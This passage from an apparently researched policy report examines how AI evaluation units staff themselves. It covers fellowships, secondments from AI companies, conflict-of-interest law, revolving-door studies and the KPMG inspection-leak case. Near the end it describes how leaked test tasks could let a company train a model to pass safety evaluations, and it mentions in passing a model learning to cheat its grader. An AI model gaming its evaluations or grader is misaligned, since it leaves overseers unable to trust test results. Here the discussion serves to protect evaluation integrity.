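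Eaves and Hartley trace part of 18F's weakness to its funding. A GSA fund lent it money, which it had to repay by charging other agencies for its work. This gave it a reason to be useful, but it also had to keep selling its services, sometimes instead of working on more important problems. It also made enemies among the contractors it undercut. They recommend core funding, a clear mandate and strong senior champions.

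A political champion can't protect a unit permanently, though. The US Digital Service had as much political protection as any team in Washington, and the next president used its position in the White House for something else. The administration is now considering moving CAISI's senior officials to the White House, where they could face the same risk. Eaves and Hartley also want digital expertise spread across agencies. A few dozen evaluators are too few to disperse, but a government could place one or two technically trained people in each department that receives their results, so that some understanding of the results would remain if the central unit closed.

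Some of 18F's work did outlast it. It had handed several products, including the Login.gov sign-in system, to its parent division, whose other programmes were unaffected at the time, according to the March email. Inspect, the evaluation software that AISI publishes for anyone to use, is a similar product, but the judgement needed to interpret its results is much harder to hand over.

Meanwhile, the privately funded fellowships continued. Horizon's 2026 cohort was its largest yet, and TechCongress placed its sixteenth cohort. Donors can withdraw funding too, but a change of president doesn't close a non-profit. The administration has also started to recruit technologists again through US Tech Force, which partners with private companies.

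### Who pays for the fellows

Fellowships without government funding depend on outside funders. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay the salaries of fellows in federal agencies and in Congress (Fortune, 2023). Horizon's first backer was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

In October 2023 Politico published an investigation of the arrangement, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Politico found Horizon fellows working for three senators who were leading on AI legislation, and another, who had come straight from OpenAI, working for a senator proposing licences for advanced AI. The funder, Open Philanthropy, had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy officer sat on Anthropic's board. Critics thought that licensing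 could entrench those companies and that the focus on long-term catastrophe drew attention away from bias, misinformation and privacy. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, replied that the programme does not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for their views on AI risk, or direct fellows to particular offices. Zwetsloot also said that government should ideally have its own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower it, and hoped fellowships like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary. Open Philanthropy said the idea that money motivated it or its grantees was misguided, and Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to charity. However, Open Philanthropy had written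 in 2022 that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, while adding that it valued ideological diversity.

Politico showed that the funder had interests and that the fellows had access, but not that a fellow had changed a bill to suit the funder. The same is true of the Washington Examiner's later article, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, which notes that Senator Jim Banks introduced a bill on chip exports after hosting a Horizon fellow. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill. Horizon told the newspaper that hosts alone decide what fellows do and that its fellows and donors span the political spectrum. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republican offices and six with Democratic ones.

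That balance between the parties is only mildly reassuring, because a funder can care about a subject without favouring either party. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, which has an obvious interest in how Congress treats digital currency, also places fellows with both Republicans and Democrats.

Funders can influence government work without giving instructions, by deciding which subjects get experts. In 2023, Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* reported that most Horizon fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, and only one worked on space. An office with a free biosecurity expert will probably do more about biosecurity. An evaluation unit whose fellows were all funded by a donor worried about engineered viruses might build excellent tests for those and weaker ones for fraud. The donor would then be shaping priorities that ministers are supposed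 to set, even if its judgment was right.

Company funding creates a more direct conflict of interest. *$1 million AI fellowship to innovate public services* (Government Technology) describes the Open-Source AI Fellowship that the UK government announced in July 2025. Meta gave $1 million to the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, to pay for 12-month placements in the government's Incubator for AI. The fellows build open-source tools for civil servants, and some may work on high-security uses. The first cohort started in January 2026, and *Government deepens private sector tech push with AI partnerships* (Horton, 2026) reports that the government presented it alongside a partnership with Anthropic.

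Meta has published open models, so it may gain if officials get used to building with them. The fellows don't test Meta's models, which limits the harm. A similar grant for evaluators would be much harder to defend, even if it went through the Turing Institute, because a fellow hoping for a second year would know which company had paid for the first. The sum is also small, since $1 million would pay about five people the top AISI salary at the exchange rate used earlier.

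The No. 10 fellowship can bring in company money less visibly. It accepts secondees who stay on their employer's payroll, and repays the employer up to £85,000. If a fellow normally earns £300,000, the company contributes at least £215,000 a year to the cost of a government post.

One of several safeguards that programmes use against this kind of influence is to pool money from many donors. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists 11 funders and $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024, but $11.8 million of that, or 39%, came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Pooling also works only when the donors want different things. Evaluators funded equally by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would not depend on any one company, but all three companies would prefer lenient tests.

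fundsforNGOs reports that Horizon says it takes no money from companies or governments. That rules out the most obvious conflict of interest, direct funding from AI companies, but still allows donations from people who own shares in them.

Disclosing funders is easy, and critics of Horizon have asked for more of it. Disclosure is currently incomplete because at least 46% of Horizon's recorded grants came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money for donors whose names need not appear in the public filings. An agency could refuse a fellow unless the programme told it who the original donors were and whether they held stakes in any company the agency tests, but it would still have to decide how to act on that information.

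Letting the agency choose its fellows gives it more control, but it can only choose from the candidates it is offered. Horizon's hosts, for example, pick from people Horizon has already selected and trained. An evaluation unit could set its own technical exam and open it to everyone, as the No. 10 team does, and leave the payroll to a non-profit. The contract should also stop fellows from reporting on their work to whoever pays them. TechCongress asks its fellows to write and give talks about their experience from time to time, which is harmless in a senator's office but awkward for an evaluator who knows what is in a confidential test.

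For evaluators, the simplest protection is for the government to pay the fellows itself. Ten fellows on Horizon's 2026 terms, including $15,000 each towards health care, would cost CAISI $1.28 million a year. That is 13% of CAISI's budget, which helps to explain why agencies accept free staff, but it is a small amount for Congress to add.

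## Secondments and leave from AI companies

Fellows usually leave their old jobs before they start in government. People on secondment, a temporary posting to another organisation, keep their old jobs and expect to return to them. A government could borrow an engineer who was training a frontier model last month, but that engineer would still be employed by an AI company.

Such arrangements differ in who pays the person, who directs their work and who expects them back.

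| Arrangement | Who pays | Who directs the work | Who expects the person back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondment from a company | The company, which may bill the government | The government | The company |
| Official posted to a company | The government | Mostly the company | The government |
| Unpaid leave from a company | The government, though company shares may keep arriving | The government | The company |
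| Part-time or reserve service | The employer, the government or both | The government, on the days served | The employer, often within days |

### Lending staff to government

In 2023 the UK's science department, which was AISI's parent until July 2026, launched a secondment scheme called Expert Exchange. According to Tech Monitor, two national academies helped the department find mid-career academics and engineers, who joined policy teams for up to nine months. Nine months is too short to train an evaluator, so a similar scheme for AI testing would suit only people who could already do the work.

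Rob Anderson, an analyst whom IBM lent to the Cabinet Office around 2011, told Tech Monitor that knowing how suppliers such as IBM work helped officials negotiate better deals. But he also thinks the government has "a dreadful corporate memory". An engineer on loan from an AI company could similarly help evaluators by telling them what to ask, though the unit would have the same trouble retaining that knowledge after the engineer left.

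The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, borrows people part-time through a scheme called Industry 100. Their employers keep paying them, and some come in for only about a day a week. This keeps their knowledge current, but the same arrangement would be risky for AI evaluation, because an engineer who saw a confidential test would be back at their AI company within days.

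The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which some fellowships use, also allows secondments. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, sets out the terms. Universities, many non-profits and federally funded research centres can lend staff to federal agencies for two years, extendable by up to two more. The agency and the lender negotiate who pays. Seconded staff can lead projects but can't formally supervise federal employees.

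For-profit companies don't qualify under the Act, which LawAI considers its biggest limitation. LawAI is unsure whether OpenAI might qualify through its non-profit part. But the exclusion is useful for an agency that tests AI companies. LawAI thinks METR would probably be eligible, so CAISI could borrow experienced evaluators who don't work for a company it tests. CAISI already offers places to guest researchers and works with non-profits. However, METR has only about 30 staff, so lending three would take away about a tenth of its workforce. Arranging a secondment usually takes three to six months, and either side can end it at any time.

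American agencies can hire company staff as temporary "experts" or "consultants", but the rules bar these hires from doing work that the agency's regular employees already do. At CAISI, that would presumably exclude ordinary evaluations.

The Pentagon has more freedom to exchange staff with companies. A 2016 law allows exchanges that generally last three months to two years, while the company keeps paying its own employee. That employee is not allowed to see trade secrets or other private information that would be commercially valuable to their company. This rule works well enough for someone fixing a payroll system, but it would make it very hard for an evaluator to examine a rival's unreleased model.

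### US Tech Force

The largest current American scheme uses unpaid leave instead. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, launched US Tech Force in December 2025 to bring in about 1,000 technologists a year for terms of one or two years. LawAI's *US Tech Force* says that OPM recruits and assesses the candidates, while individual agencies hire and pay them. Fortune (2025) reports expected salaries of $150,000 to $200,000, so most recruits would earn about as much as CAISI's experienced staff.

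About 30 companies joined as partners, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, all of which train models that governments may want to test. OPM later added others, such as Scale AI and Cognition AI. The partners offer training and mentoring, promise to consider former participants for jobs, and can nominate their own employees.

Most Tech Force participants are young technologists who don't have a company job to go back to. The participants on leave from companies are experienced managers who lead the younger staff. OPM wanted more than 100 of these managers, but progress has been slow. In late May, the first was about to start at OPM, and "15 plus" more were waiting for a suitable agency, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026). OPM doesn't appear to have published a newer figure.

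The programme as a whole has grown faster. About 10 people had started work by late May and about 60 by June. On 17 November OPM's director, Scott Kupor, put the number at about 500, half the goal for the first group, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Kupor said the programme was "going really well". Officials at other agencies have blamed delays on slow onboarding paperwork and the federal hiring preference for military veterans.

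None of this bears much on AI evaluation, because the projects Tech Force lists are mainly about building applications, modernising data and helping agencies use AI. LawAI argues that evaluation would fit the programme and might attract better candidates. It also recommends letting people who complete the programme take permanent federal jobs without a new competition, ideally at any time in the following three years. A House bill introduced in November would also speed up the move to a permanent job (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). That would help an evaluation unit keep a good recruit, but it would do little to retain managers whose companies are holding their jobs open.

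### Shares that keep arriving

Technology companies pay many of their staff partly in restricted stock units, which are promised shares that "vest", or become the employee's property, over several years. People who resign usually lose their unvested shares, which could cost a senior engineer far more than a year's government salary. People on leave may keep them, but the company would then be giving shares to a federal employee, and a criminal law known as section 209 bans outside pay for government work.

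OPM asked the Justice Department whether Tech Force managers could keep their shares. The department's Office of Legal Counsel replied on 3 March 2026 that they generally could (*Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209*, 2026). The opinion covers only shares the company had already awarded, and it is not a guarantee for any particular person, because the answer depends on the facts of each case.

The lawyers worked from an imaginary example. "Company A" is a large, publicly traded technology company with many kinds of business and customer. In December 2024 it awards an employee shares that vest quarterly over three years, provided the employee still works there. In January 2026 the employee takes a year's unpaid leave to join a federal agency. The shares keep vesting, as they would during any other leave.

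Section 209 applies only if there is "an intentional, direct link" between the outside money and the government job. The lawyers look for one by weighing six factors:

1. **Dealings between the company and the agency.** Company A has a contract with the agency. This could be a problem if the agency were small and the contract large, or if the company depended on it for much of its income.
2. **The employee's power to help the company.** OPM said that Tech Force staff would work on separate technology projects and would not make policy. It also told the lawyers to assume that they would stand aside from anything affecting their company.
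3. **The company's stated purpose.** Companies will confirm that the shares aren't payment for government work. The lawyers give this little weight, since no company is likely to admit the opposite.
4. **Other signs of the company's motive.** Companies use these shares to reward past work and persuade people to stay. The lawyers advise companies to make any discretionary awards before deciding whom to nominate, and warn that new awards during the government job could break the law.
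5. **Whether people outside government get the same.** The best evidence is that the company has also let people keep their shares while on leave for other jobs. Parental or medical leave counts for less. If only people in government jobs kept their health insurance, that could be a problem.
6. **What the payments depend on.** Company A fixed the amounts and dates in 2024, and they don't change when the employee joins the government.

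This reasoning is persuasive on the narrow question of whether Company A is paying for government work. If the shares would also have vested during a year spent teaching at a school, the company probably isn't using them to buy influence. But someone can favour a company because they own its shares, whatever the company intended when it awarded them. A different law, section 208, deals with that by requiring federal employees to stand aside from matters in which they have a financial interest, and the opinion assumes that they will.

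### An evaluator on leave from an AI company

Suppose an engineer at a frontier AI company takes a year's leave to test models at CAISI. The engineer has $1.2 million in unvested shares, which vest in 12 equal quarterly instalments. If the share price stays the same, the four instalments that vest during the year will be worth $400,000, about twice CAISI's highest salary.

The engineer could easily satisfy several of the six factors. The company could state that the shares are for past work, keep to the original dates, and show that it treats other kinds of leave the same way. It would have to avoid giving the engineer a special award just before the nomination. But some of the opinion's other assumptions fit an AI testing centre badly.

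| What the opinion assumes | The engineer at CAISI |
|---|---|
| The company's dealings with the agency are a small part of the work of either | CAISI's main work includes testing models from a handful of companies, including this one |
| The company has many kinds of business | True of Google, but OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on their leading models, so a test result could matter more to the share price |
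| The company has settled rules on pay and leave | The opinion leaves start-ups aside, partly because their rules are less settled, and doesn't define a start-up |
| The employee doesn't make policy | True on paper, but an evaluator's findings could persuade officials to delay a model |
| The employee stands aside from matters affecting the company | This could remove most of the job |

Recusal, or standing aside, is the most serious difficulty. Suppose CAISI's evaluators spend 60% of their time testing models from five companies, split equally among the companies, 25% building tests for all five companies' models, and 15% on general statistical methods and teaching colleagues. The engineer's usefulness then depends on how broadly CAISI's ethics lawyers interpret "affecting".

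| The engineer stands aside from | Work lost | Work left |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of their own company's models | 12% | 88% |
| Tests of rivals' models as well | 60% | 40% |
| Building the shared tests as well | 85% | 15% |

The proportions are invented, but the pattern would be similar for any agency that tests only a few competing firms. A manager on leave from OpenAI, by contrast, could spend a year modernising old databases at the housing department and perhaps never have to recuse themselves, as long as someone else chose which AI products to buy.

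OPM told the Justice Department to assume recusal from "any matter affecting their origin company". On a plain reading, this could include tests of rivals, because a company may win customers if its competitor has to delay a model. But Section 208 covers only matters with a direct and predictable effect on the person's finances, and the opinion doesn't discuss rivals. CAISI's lawyers would have to decide case by case.

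Under the narrow interpretation, the engineer would still have plenty to do, but most of it would be testing competitors' models while holding shares that might rise if those competitors did badly. The competitors would also have to let a rival's employee use their unreleased models, including versions without safeguards. Since testing at CAISI is voluntary, they could refuse. Borrowing one engineer from each company wouldn't solve this, because each company's models would then be tested by a team of its rivals' staff.

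According to the opinion, a company with an unusually strong relationship with an agency may be wise not to grant employees leave to work there, although the law wouldn't require it to refuse as long as the other safeguards were in place. CAISI could follow the same principle and refuse applicants on leave from any company whose models it tests. Those applicants could still work elsewhere in government.

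If CAISI still wanted such people, it could hire them only for the last 15%. An engineer who has watched a model learn to cheat its grader could spend three months teaching evaluators to recognise the signs, using old or open models and without seeing any confidential tests. But the engineer could teach much of this in technical briefings without joining the government.

### What the ethics lawyers said

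In Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*, several lawyers objected to the Tech Force arrangement. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, thinks the main danger lies in section 208. He said, for example, that advising the government on AI while holding AI shares "would have been a no-go" in the Bush administration. An ethics lawyer would have to watch someone in that position constantly to see when they should stand aside.

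Cynthia Brown, of the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, asked why the government was replacing technologists it had recently pushed out with people who might still be "beholden to an outside employer". Brown argued that if the new people were better suited to the work, they should leave their companies to do it. Michael Fallings, an employment lawyer, asked which employer they would be more loyal to and expected unforeseen problems.

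OPM replied that the opinion provided clarity and would help the government recruit people for temporary service. In *Pounding the Rock at OPM* (Kupor, 2026), OPM's director called the loss of shares an "existential challenge" for such schemes, because nearly everyone the agency wants to recruit from the private sector owns shares. The opinion binds the whole executive branch, and OPM plans to use it for more exchange programmes.

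Kupor accepts that conflicts of interest pose some risk but thinks the government has worried too much about risks and too little about benefits. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump's Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026) quotes a remark that "the ethics lawyers hate me when I say this", followed by an assurance that OPM can deal with the ethics issues. Kupor told Rogelberg (2026), in *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce*, that OPM would not, for example, let someone from a company make purchasing decisions.

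The ban on purchasing is a reasonable safeguard for a programme that mostly builds software, and Kupor is right that losing several years of shares would put off many good candidates. But evaluators don't buy anything, so the ban wouldn't stop an engineer on leave from bending a result by choosing an easy set of tasks or ending the tests a day early. The ethics lawyers' objections are therefore stronger for AI evaluation than for most Tech Force jobs.

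### A reserve for emergencies

Conflicts of interest might be more acceptable in an emergency. Suppose criminals use an AI model to attack power companies, and the government needs 50 specialists by the weekend to work out what the model can do. CAISI couldn't supply them, and LawAI found that even the faster hiring routes usually take three to six months. Keeping hundreds of specialists on staff for rare emergencies would be very expensive.

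LawAI therefore proposes a national AI reserve corps. The government would recruit specialists from companies, universities and non-profits, give them security clearances in advance, and call them up in a crisis. Between crises they would keep their ordinary jobs and perhaps train together twice a year. Former officials told LawAI that civilian reserves are prone to confusion about who is in charge, which the training is meant to reduce.

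Reservists would be "special government employees", a status for people an agency expects to need for at most 130 days a year. The ban on outside pay doesn't apply to them, so their companies could keep paying their full salaries. They would still have to recuse themselves from matters that directly affect their own finances, although an agency can sometimes grant a waiver.

Using company staff as an emergency reserve is better than bringing them in on year-long leave. Their knowledge would be current, the work would last days or weeks, and the government would pay only when it needed them. But the reserve would be weakest when one company's model caused the emergency, because the people who understood that model best would work for the company under investigation and might need a waiver to take part. Many of the remaining specialists would work for its competitors.

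Companies might also be reluctant to release people. In a serious incident, an AI company would want its best security engineers to check its own systems. LawAI gives the same warning about universities, which can end a secondment whenever they like.

A government could reduce both problems by separating the job of explaining the model from the job of testing it. The company's engineers could explain the model and answer questions while remaining company employees, as they might in any accident investigation. The people testing the model and advising ministers could come from universities, non-profits, open training projects and the government's own former evaluators, who would already know its methods. Engineers from other companies could help them with narrow technical tasks, such as adapting software, without taking part in the findings.

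LawAI compares several places that could host the reserve. NIST has CAISI, whose staff know which skills a crisis would require, but CAISI is small, busy and inexperienced in emergencies. The Department of Homeland Security has more experience, but several AI company researchers told LawAI they would be less willing to work for it. The White House could attract people more easily, but a new president could repurpose the reserve, as happened to the US Digital Service.

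A reserve can't replace permanent evaluators, whichever organization houses it. Permanent staff are needed to notice that a model is dangerous before there is an emergency, and to judge what the reservists report. The 130-day limit is about half of a normal working year, so an agency short of money could misuse reservists as part-time evaluators whose companies paid their salaries. The law creating a reserve should limit its use to declared emergencies and exercises.

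### Posting evaluators to companies

OPM wants to create more postings in which federal employees spend time at companies and then return, according to FedScoop's *OPM wants to leverage talent exchanges that would place feds in industry*. Kevin Hennecken, who leads Tech Force, said that NASA staff could already visit aerospace companies, but as far as Hennecken knew, only for a week or two. Hennecken argued that people who want to understand something deeply are better off staying longer.

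The obvious reason for evaluators to take a secondment is to practise reinforcement learning at frontier scale, which they can't do in a university or on an open project. On a two-week visit, an evaluator might see only presentations. In six months, they could join a training team, predict how a model would respond to a new set of tasks, and find out why the prediction was wrong. Confidentiality rules might stop them from sharing the company's training recipe, but they could still recognise a similar failure elsewhere.

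The financial cost is small. Six months' pay at CAISI's highest non-manager salary is about $94,000. If two people from a team of 20 were each away for six months a year, the team would lose 5% of its working time.

The loss of independence is harder to estimate, but it should be smaller than for company staff on leave, because the evaluator would own no shares in the company and would have a government job to return to. CAISI could bar them from testing that company's models for a year afterwards, which in the earlier example would rule out 12% of their work. They could still test other companies' models and help build shared tests. By the end of that year, much of what they had learned would have reached their colleagues.

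The evaluator might still come back with friends at the company and a more generous view of its methods. The company would also have had six months to assess them as a possible hire. The Pentagon's exchange law partly addresses this by requiring an official who goes to a company to work for the government afterwards for twice as long as the posting lasted. Six months away would mean at least another year in government.

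An evaluator posted to an AI company would also know how the government planned to test the company's next model, and might reveal confidential details just by the questions they asked. The safest time for a posting would be just after the unit had replaced its main tests and before the evaluator had seen the new ones.

AI companies would have to agree, and they have less reason to than the aerospace companies that Hennecken says are keen to exchange staff with NASA. NASA is an important customer for the aerospace companies, while an evaluator might return to government with a sharper idea of what an AI company had left out of its safety argument. AI companies may therefore prefer to place visitors in a policy or product team, where they would learn little about how models are trained. A government should turn down such offers and send its evaluators to an open project instead.

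Hands-on postings for two or three experienced people at a time would probably teach them enough to justify the loss of independence. A posting would suit someone who already knew how to run an evaluation and had several years left on their contract. A new recruit would be more likely to adopt the company's assumptions, and could take a job there before the unit had gained anything from the posting.

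## How the prospect of an industry job affects regulators' decisions

An evaluator who owns no company shares and never goes on secondment may still hope to work for an AI company. That hope could influence how they test models long before they apply for a job. Nobody appears to have measured this effect among AI evaluators, but economists have studied it in several other professions. Officials in some of them were lenient toward the firms that later hired them, while in others the prospect of a better job seems to have made people work harder.

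### Two hypotheses

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, set out two competing explanations. Under the "rent-seeking" hypothesis, firms hire officials for their influence over former colleagues, or to reward favourable treatment. An official who expects this will put effort into making contacts and may go easy on likely employers. Under the "human capital" hypothesis, firms hire officials for their skill and their knowledge of the rules. An official then has a reason to become an expert and to prove it by being strict.

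Researchers can test these ideas by comparing the decisions officials made before leaving for industry with those of colleagues who stayed. The officials who left should have been softer if rent-seeking dominates and tougher if human capital dominates. Under either hypothesis, the difference should be largest when the new employer has the most use for the official's experience.

The same official might be strict with most firms and lenient with a future employer, so it matters whether a study looks at all of the official's decisions or only at those affecting that employer.

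Officials can favour firms that might later hire them without making a secret deal, because they can work out what firms reward by watching whom those firms hire. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that a bribe, by contrast, requires an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose. The usual anti-corruption measures therefore can't detect this kind of favouritism.

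### Patent examiners

The best evidence of favouritism comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Most inventors apply for patents through specialist law firms, which often hire former examiners. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked about 1.02 million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that filed them.

Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them than to other firms, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. The lower estimates account for some examiners being more generous to everyone and some firms filing better applications. Examiners could not pick out a favourite firm's easy cases, because the patent office assigns applications roughly at random within each specialist group.

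The prospect of a job seems to explain examiners' leniency towards future employers better than admiration does. An examiner who admired a firm's applications might both approve them and want to work there, but examiners who later left were also lenient towards other firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer, approving about 5 percentage points more of their applications. They favoured firms near their old universities too, whereas examiners who stayed in government did not. The bias was stronger in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from other patents, which suggests that the inventions were weaker.

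The study can't show whether the hope of a law firm job also makes examiners work harder. Tabakovic and Wollmann say this is one reason their results alone don't justify restricting examiners' later jobs.

### Securities lawyers and bank regulators

deHaan and colleagues found nearly the opposite at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 31% had left for private law firms. The researchers judged toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether prosecutors brought criminal charges as well, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

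In cases with damages, SEC lawyers who later joined law firms won more money than their colleagues. The pattern was clearer for those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. Moving from the median to the 75th percentile on this measure was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher chance of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher chance of charges against the chief executive. On a few measures, though, enforcement was weaker among lawyers based in Washington and those who joined firms with many former SEC staff, which suggests some rent-seeking.

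The study's main weakness is that it covers only cases in which the SEC had already filed charges. A lawyer who wanted to help a future employer could do more by letting an investigation lapse, and the SEC doesn't publish those decisions. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight made a similar point in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His group had found that current and former SEC staff were in contact long before cases reached litigation.

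The study also found that lawyers who had come to the SEC from private law firms were no tougher or softer than the others. This is mildly reassuring for a government that wants to hire from AI companies, but the sample was small. Older studies of the Federal Communications Commission found that commissioners with industry experience were more sympathetic to the industry, although political allegiance may explain this difference.

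*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses about 34,000 online CVs of current and former bank regulators. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was strict, whereas fewer should have left if banks reward leniency. The number of people joining the regulators also rose at such times, by about six times as much as the number leaving.

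Researchers have suggested that people become bank regulators partly to learn the rules, and can then use that knowledge to get jobs at banks. Under this hypothesis, called "regulatory schooling", regulators have a reason to make the rules complicated but no reason to be lenient. An AI evaluator could similarly gain from a testing method that few other people understood.

CVs are weak evidence of how individual regulators behave, because they don't show what any regulator decided. Banks facing enforcement may hire regulators because they need more people who know the rules, whether those people were strict or lenient. Lucca and colleagues call their test "admittedly naïve" to some extent.

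### Credit-rating analysts

Credit-rating analysts work for private companies, but their job is similar to a regulator's. They judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the investment banks and other firms they rate often hire them.

In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) compared the ratings of analysts at credit rating agencies with those from other agencies. They found that analysts inflated their ratings of future employers before changing jobs, but not their ratings of other firms. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the effect as modest, at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation in the ratings. According to deHaan and colleagues, a 2013 draft of the paper found that these analysts tended to be tough until their last year at the agency.

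*The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) found both effects among the same 245 analysts at Moody's, a large rating agency, who produced 24,406 ratings between 2000 and 2009. The study measured accuracy by how much Moody's later corrected each rating. An analyst one standard deviation more accurate than average was 78% more likely to get a job at a leading bank that sold the products Moody's rated, an increase of 5.5 percentage points.

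Good analysts might have been accurate whatever their job prospects, so Kempf also looked at what happened when an analyst's chances of being hired changed. A one-standard-deviation rise in those chances improved accuracy by an estimated 38% to 44%. But analysts who were optimistic about a particular bank's products were more likely to get a job at that bank, while optimism in general didn't help them.

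### Why the findings differ

The results depend partly on how much freedom the official has and whether an employer can see good work.

| Group | Freedom to decide alone | How visible good work is | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiners | High, because busy supervisors approve most decisions | Low, because a bad patent may take years to show | Lenient to future employers |
| SEC lawyers | Lower, because they work in teams and face opposing lawyers | High, because charges and damages are public | Tougher on average |
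| Rating analysts | Substantial | High, because a separate team later corrects the ratings | More accurate overall, but lenient to future employers |

The effect on a regulator's decisions also depends on what the prospective employer wants. A patent law firm wants the examiner to approve its applications, and a bank wants high ratings for its products. By contrast, a law firm that defends companies against the SEC may gain from strict enforcement, which brings it clients.

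CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) also finds that conclusions vary between agencies and can even vary within one. It cites a study by Randall and Thomas, who argue that the revolving door may expose the SEC's division heads to cultural biases.

### How KPMG got the inspectors' list

People who move between jobs can also do harm by taking secrets with them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, inspects a selection of audits each year and keeps its choices secret until it notifies the audit firm. In its 2013 inspections, it found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it examined. KPMG wanted better results, and the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), a settlement in which the firm admitted the facts, describes what KPMG did next.

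KPMG hired Brian Sweet, who had been on the PCAOB team that inspected it. Before leaving the PCAOB in April 2015, Sweet copied confidential files, including that year's list of KPMG audits due for inspection and the criteria for choosing them. He later testified that on his second day at KPMG, David Middendorf, a senior partner, reminded him who was now paying his salary. Sweet handed over the list within days. The list came too late to change much, because KPMG had already locked the files for all but two of the audits.

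Sweet also urged KPMG to hire Cynthia Holder, a friend still at the PCAOB. While that was under discussion, Holder sent Sweet a confidential document and revealed that the PCAOB had cancelled one of its inspections. Holder joined KPMG in August.

The next leak came from Jeffrey Wada, an inspector still working at the PCAOB who was angry at missing a promotion. In March 2016 he phoned Holder and read out the names of 13 KPMG clients due for inspection. This time auditors could still edit their files, and KPMG staff reviewed and revised the papers for seven banks. A partner told colleagues that the revisions were routine work.

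The PCAOB's inspectors then did not criticize how KPMG had audited banks' general allowances for bad loans, previously a weak point. They praised the quality of two of the revised audits. In early 2017 Wada shared the next year's list, and Middendorf called it "too good not to use". But one of the partners Sweet warned became suspicious. The partner's concerns reached KPMG's management, which reported the matter to the PCAOB.

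The PCAOB inspected ten other bank audits to replace the ones KPMG had known about. Six had deficiencies in the same area. If each of the seven revised audits had also had a 60% chance of failing, the chance of all seven passing would have been

0.4⁷ ≈ 0.0016

or about 1 in 600. The two groups may have differed, and the inspectors may have looked harder once they knew about the leak, but luck is not a plausible explanation.

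### Penalties and later rulings

KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in June 2019 for illicitly using PCAOB data and for widespread cheating on its internal training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019).

In March 2019 a jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud but acquitted them of conspiring to defraud the SEC. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, and both stayed free on bail while they appealed. Holder pleaded guilty and served eight months. Sweet and two KPMG partners, Thomas Whittle and David Britt, also pleaded guilty.

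None of these convictions survived. Wire fraud has to involve money or property, and later rulings in other cases narrowed what counts as property. In July 2023, prosecutors conceded in a *Motion Information Statement* to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit that the inspection lists didn't qualify, because their only value lay in the "exercise of regulatory power". The court sent the case back for dismissal that December, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reports that a judge then cleared Holder as well, and that the other three guilty pleas had also been thrown out. The rulings were about the meaning of "property" and didn't change the facts that KPMG had admitted.

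### What a similar leak would do to AI tests

If secret test tasks leaked, a company could train a model on them, much as KPMG tidied up the audits on the PCAOB's list. Even without the tasks, a company would benefit from knowing that the next evaluation would concentrate on biology. It could strengthen its safeguards there and leave weaknesses in cybersecurity for later.

KPMG could use the list only while the audit files could still be changed. An AI company would have more time, because it can fine-tune a model shortly before release.

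The PCAOB's inspectors mistook the revised audits for good work, and evaluators could just as easily mistake the effect of a leak for better safeguards. They could check by writing new requests of the same kind and difficulty. If a model refuses nearly all the old requests but complies with many of the new ones, the company may have trained on the old ones, deliberately or by accident.

Current staff can also leak an evaluation unit's tests, so watching only the people who resign won't protect them. Wada was still at the PCAOB when he passed the lists to a friend and former colleague. Former AISI or CAISI staff at an AI company will also have friends in government, and an evaluator could reveal a lot to one of them by complaining about a difficult week at work.

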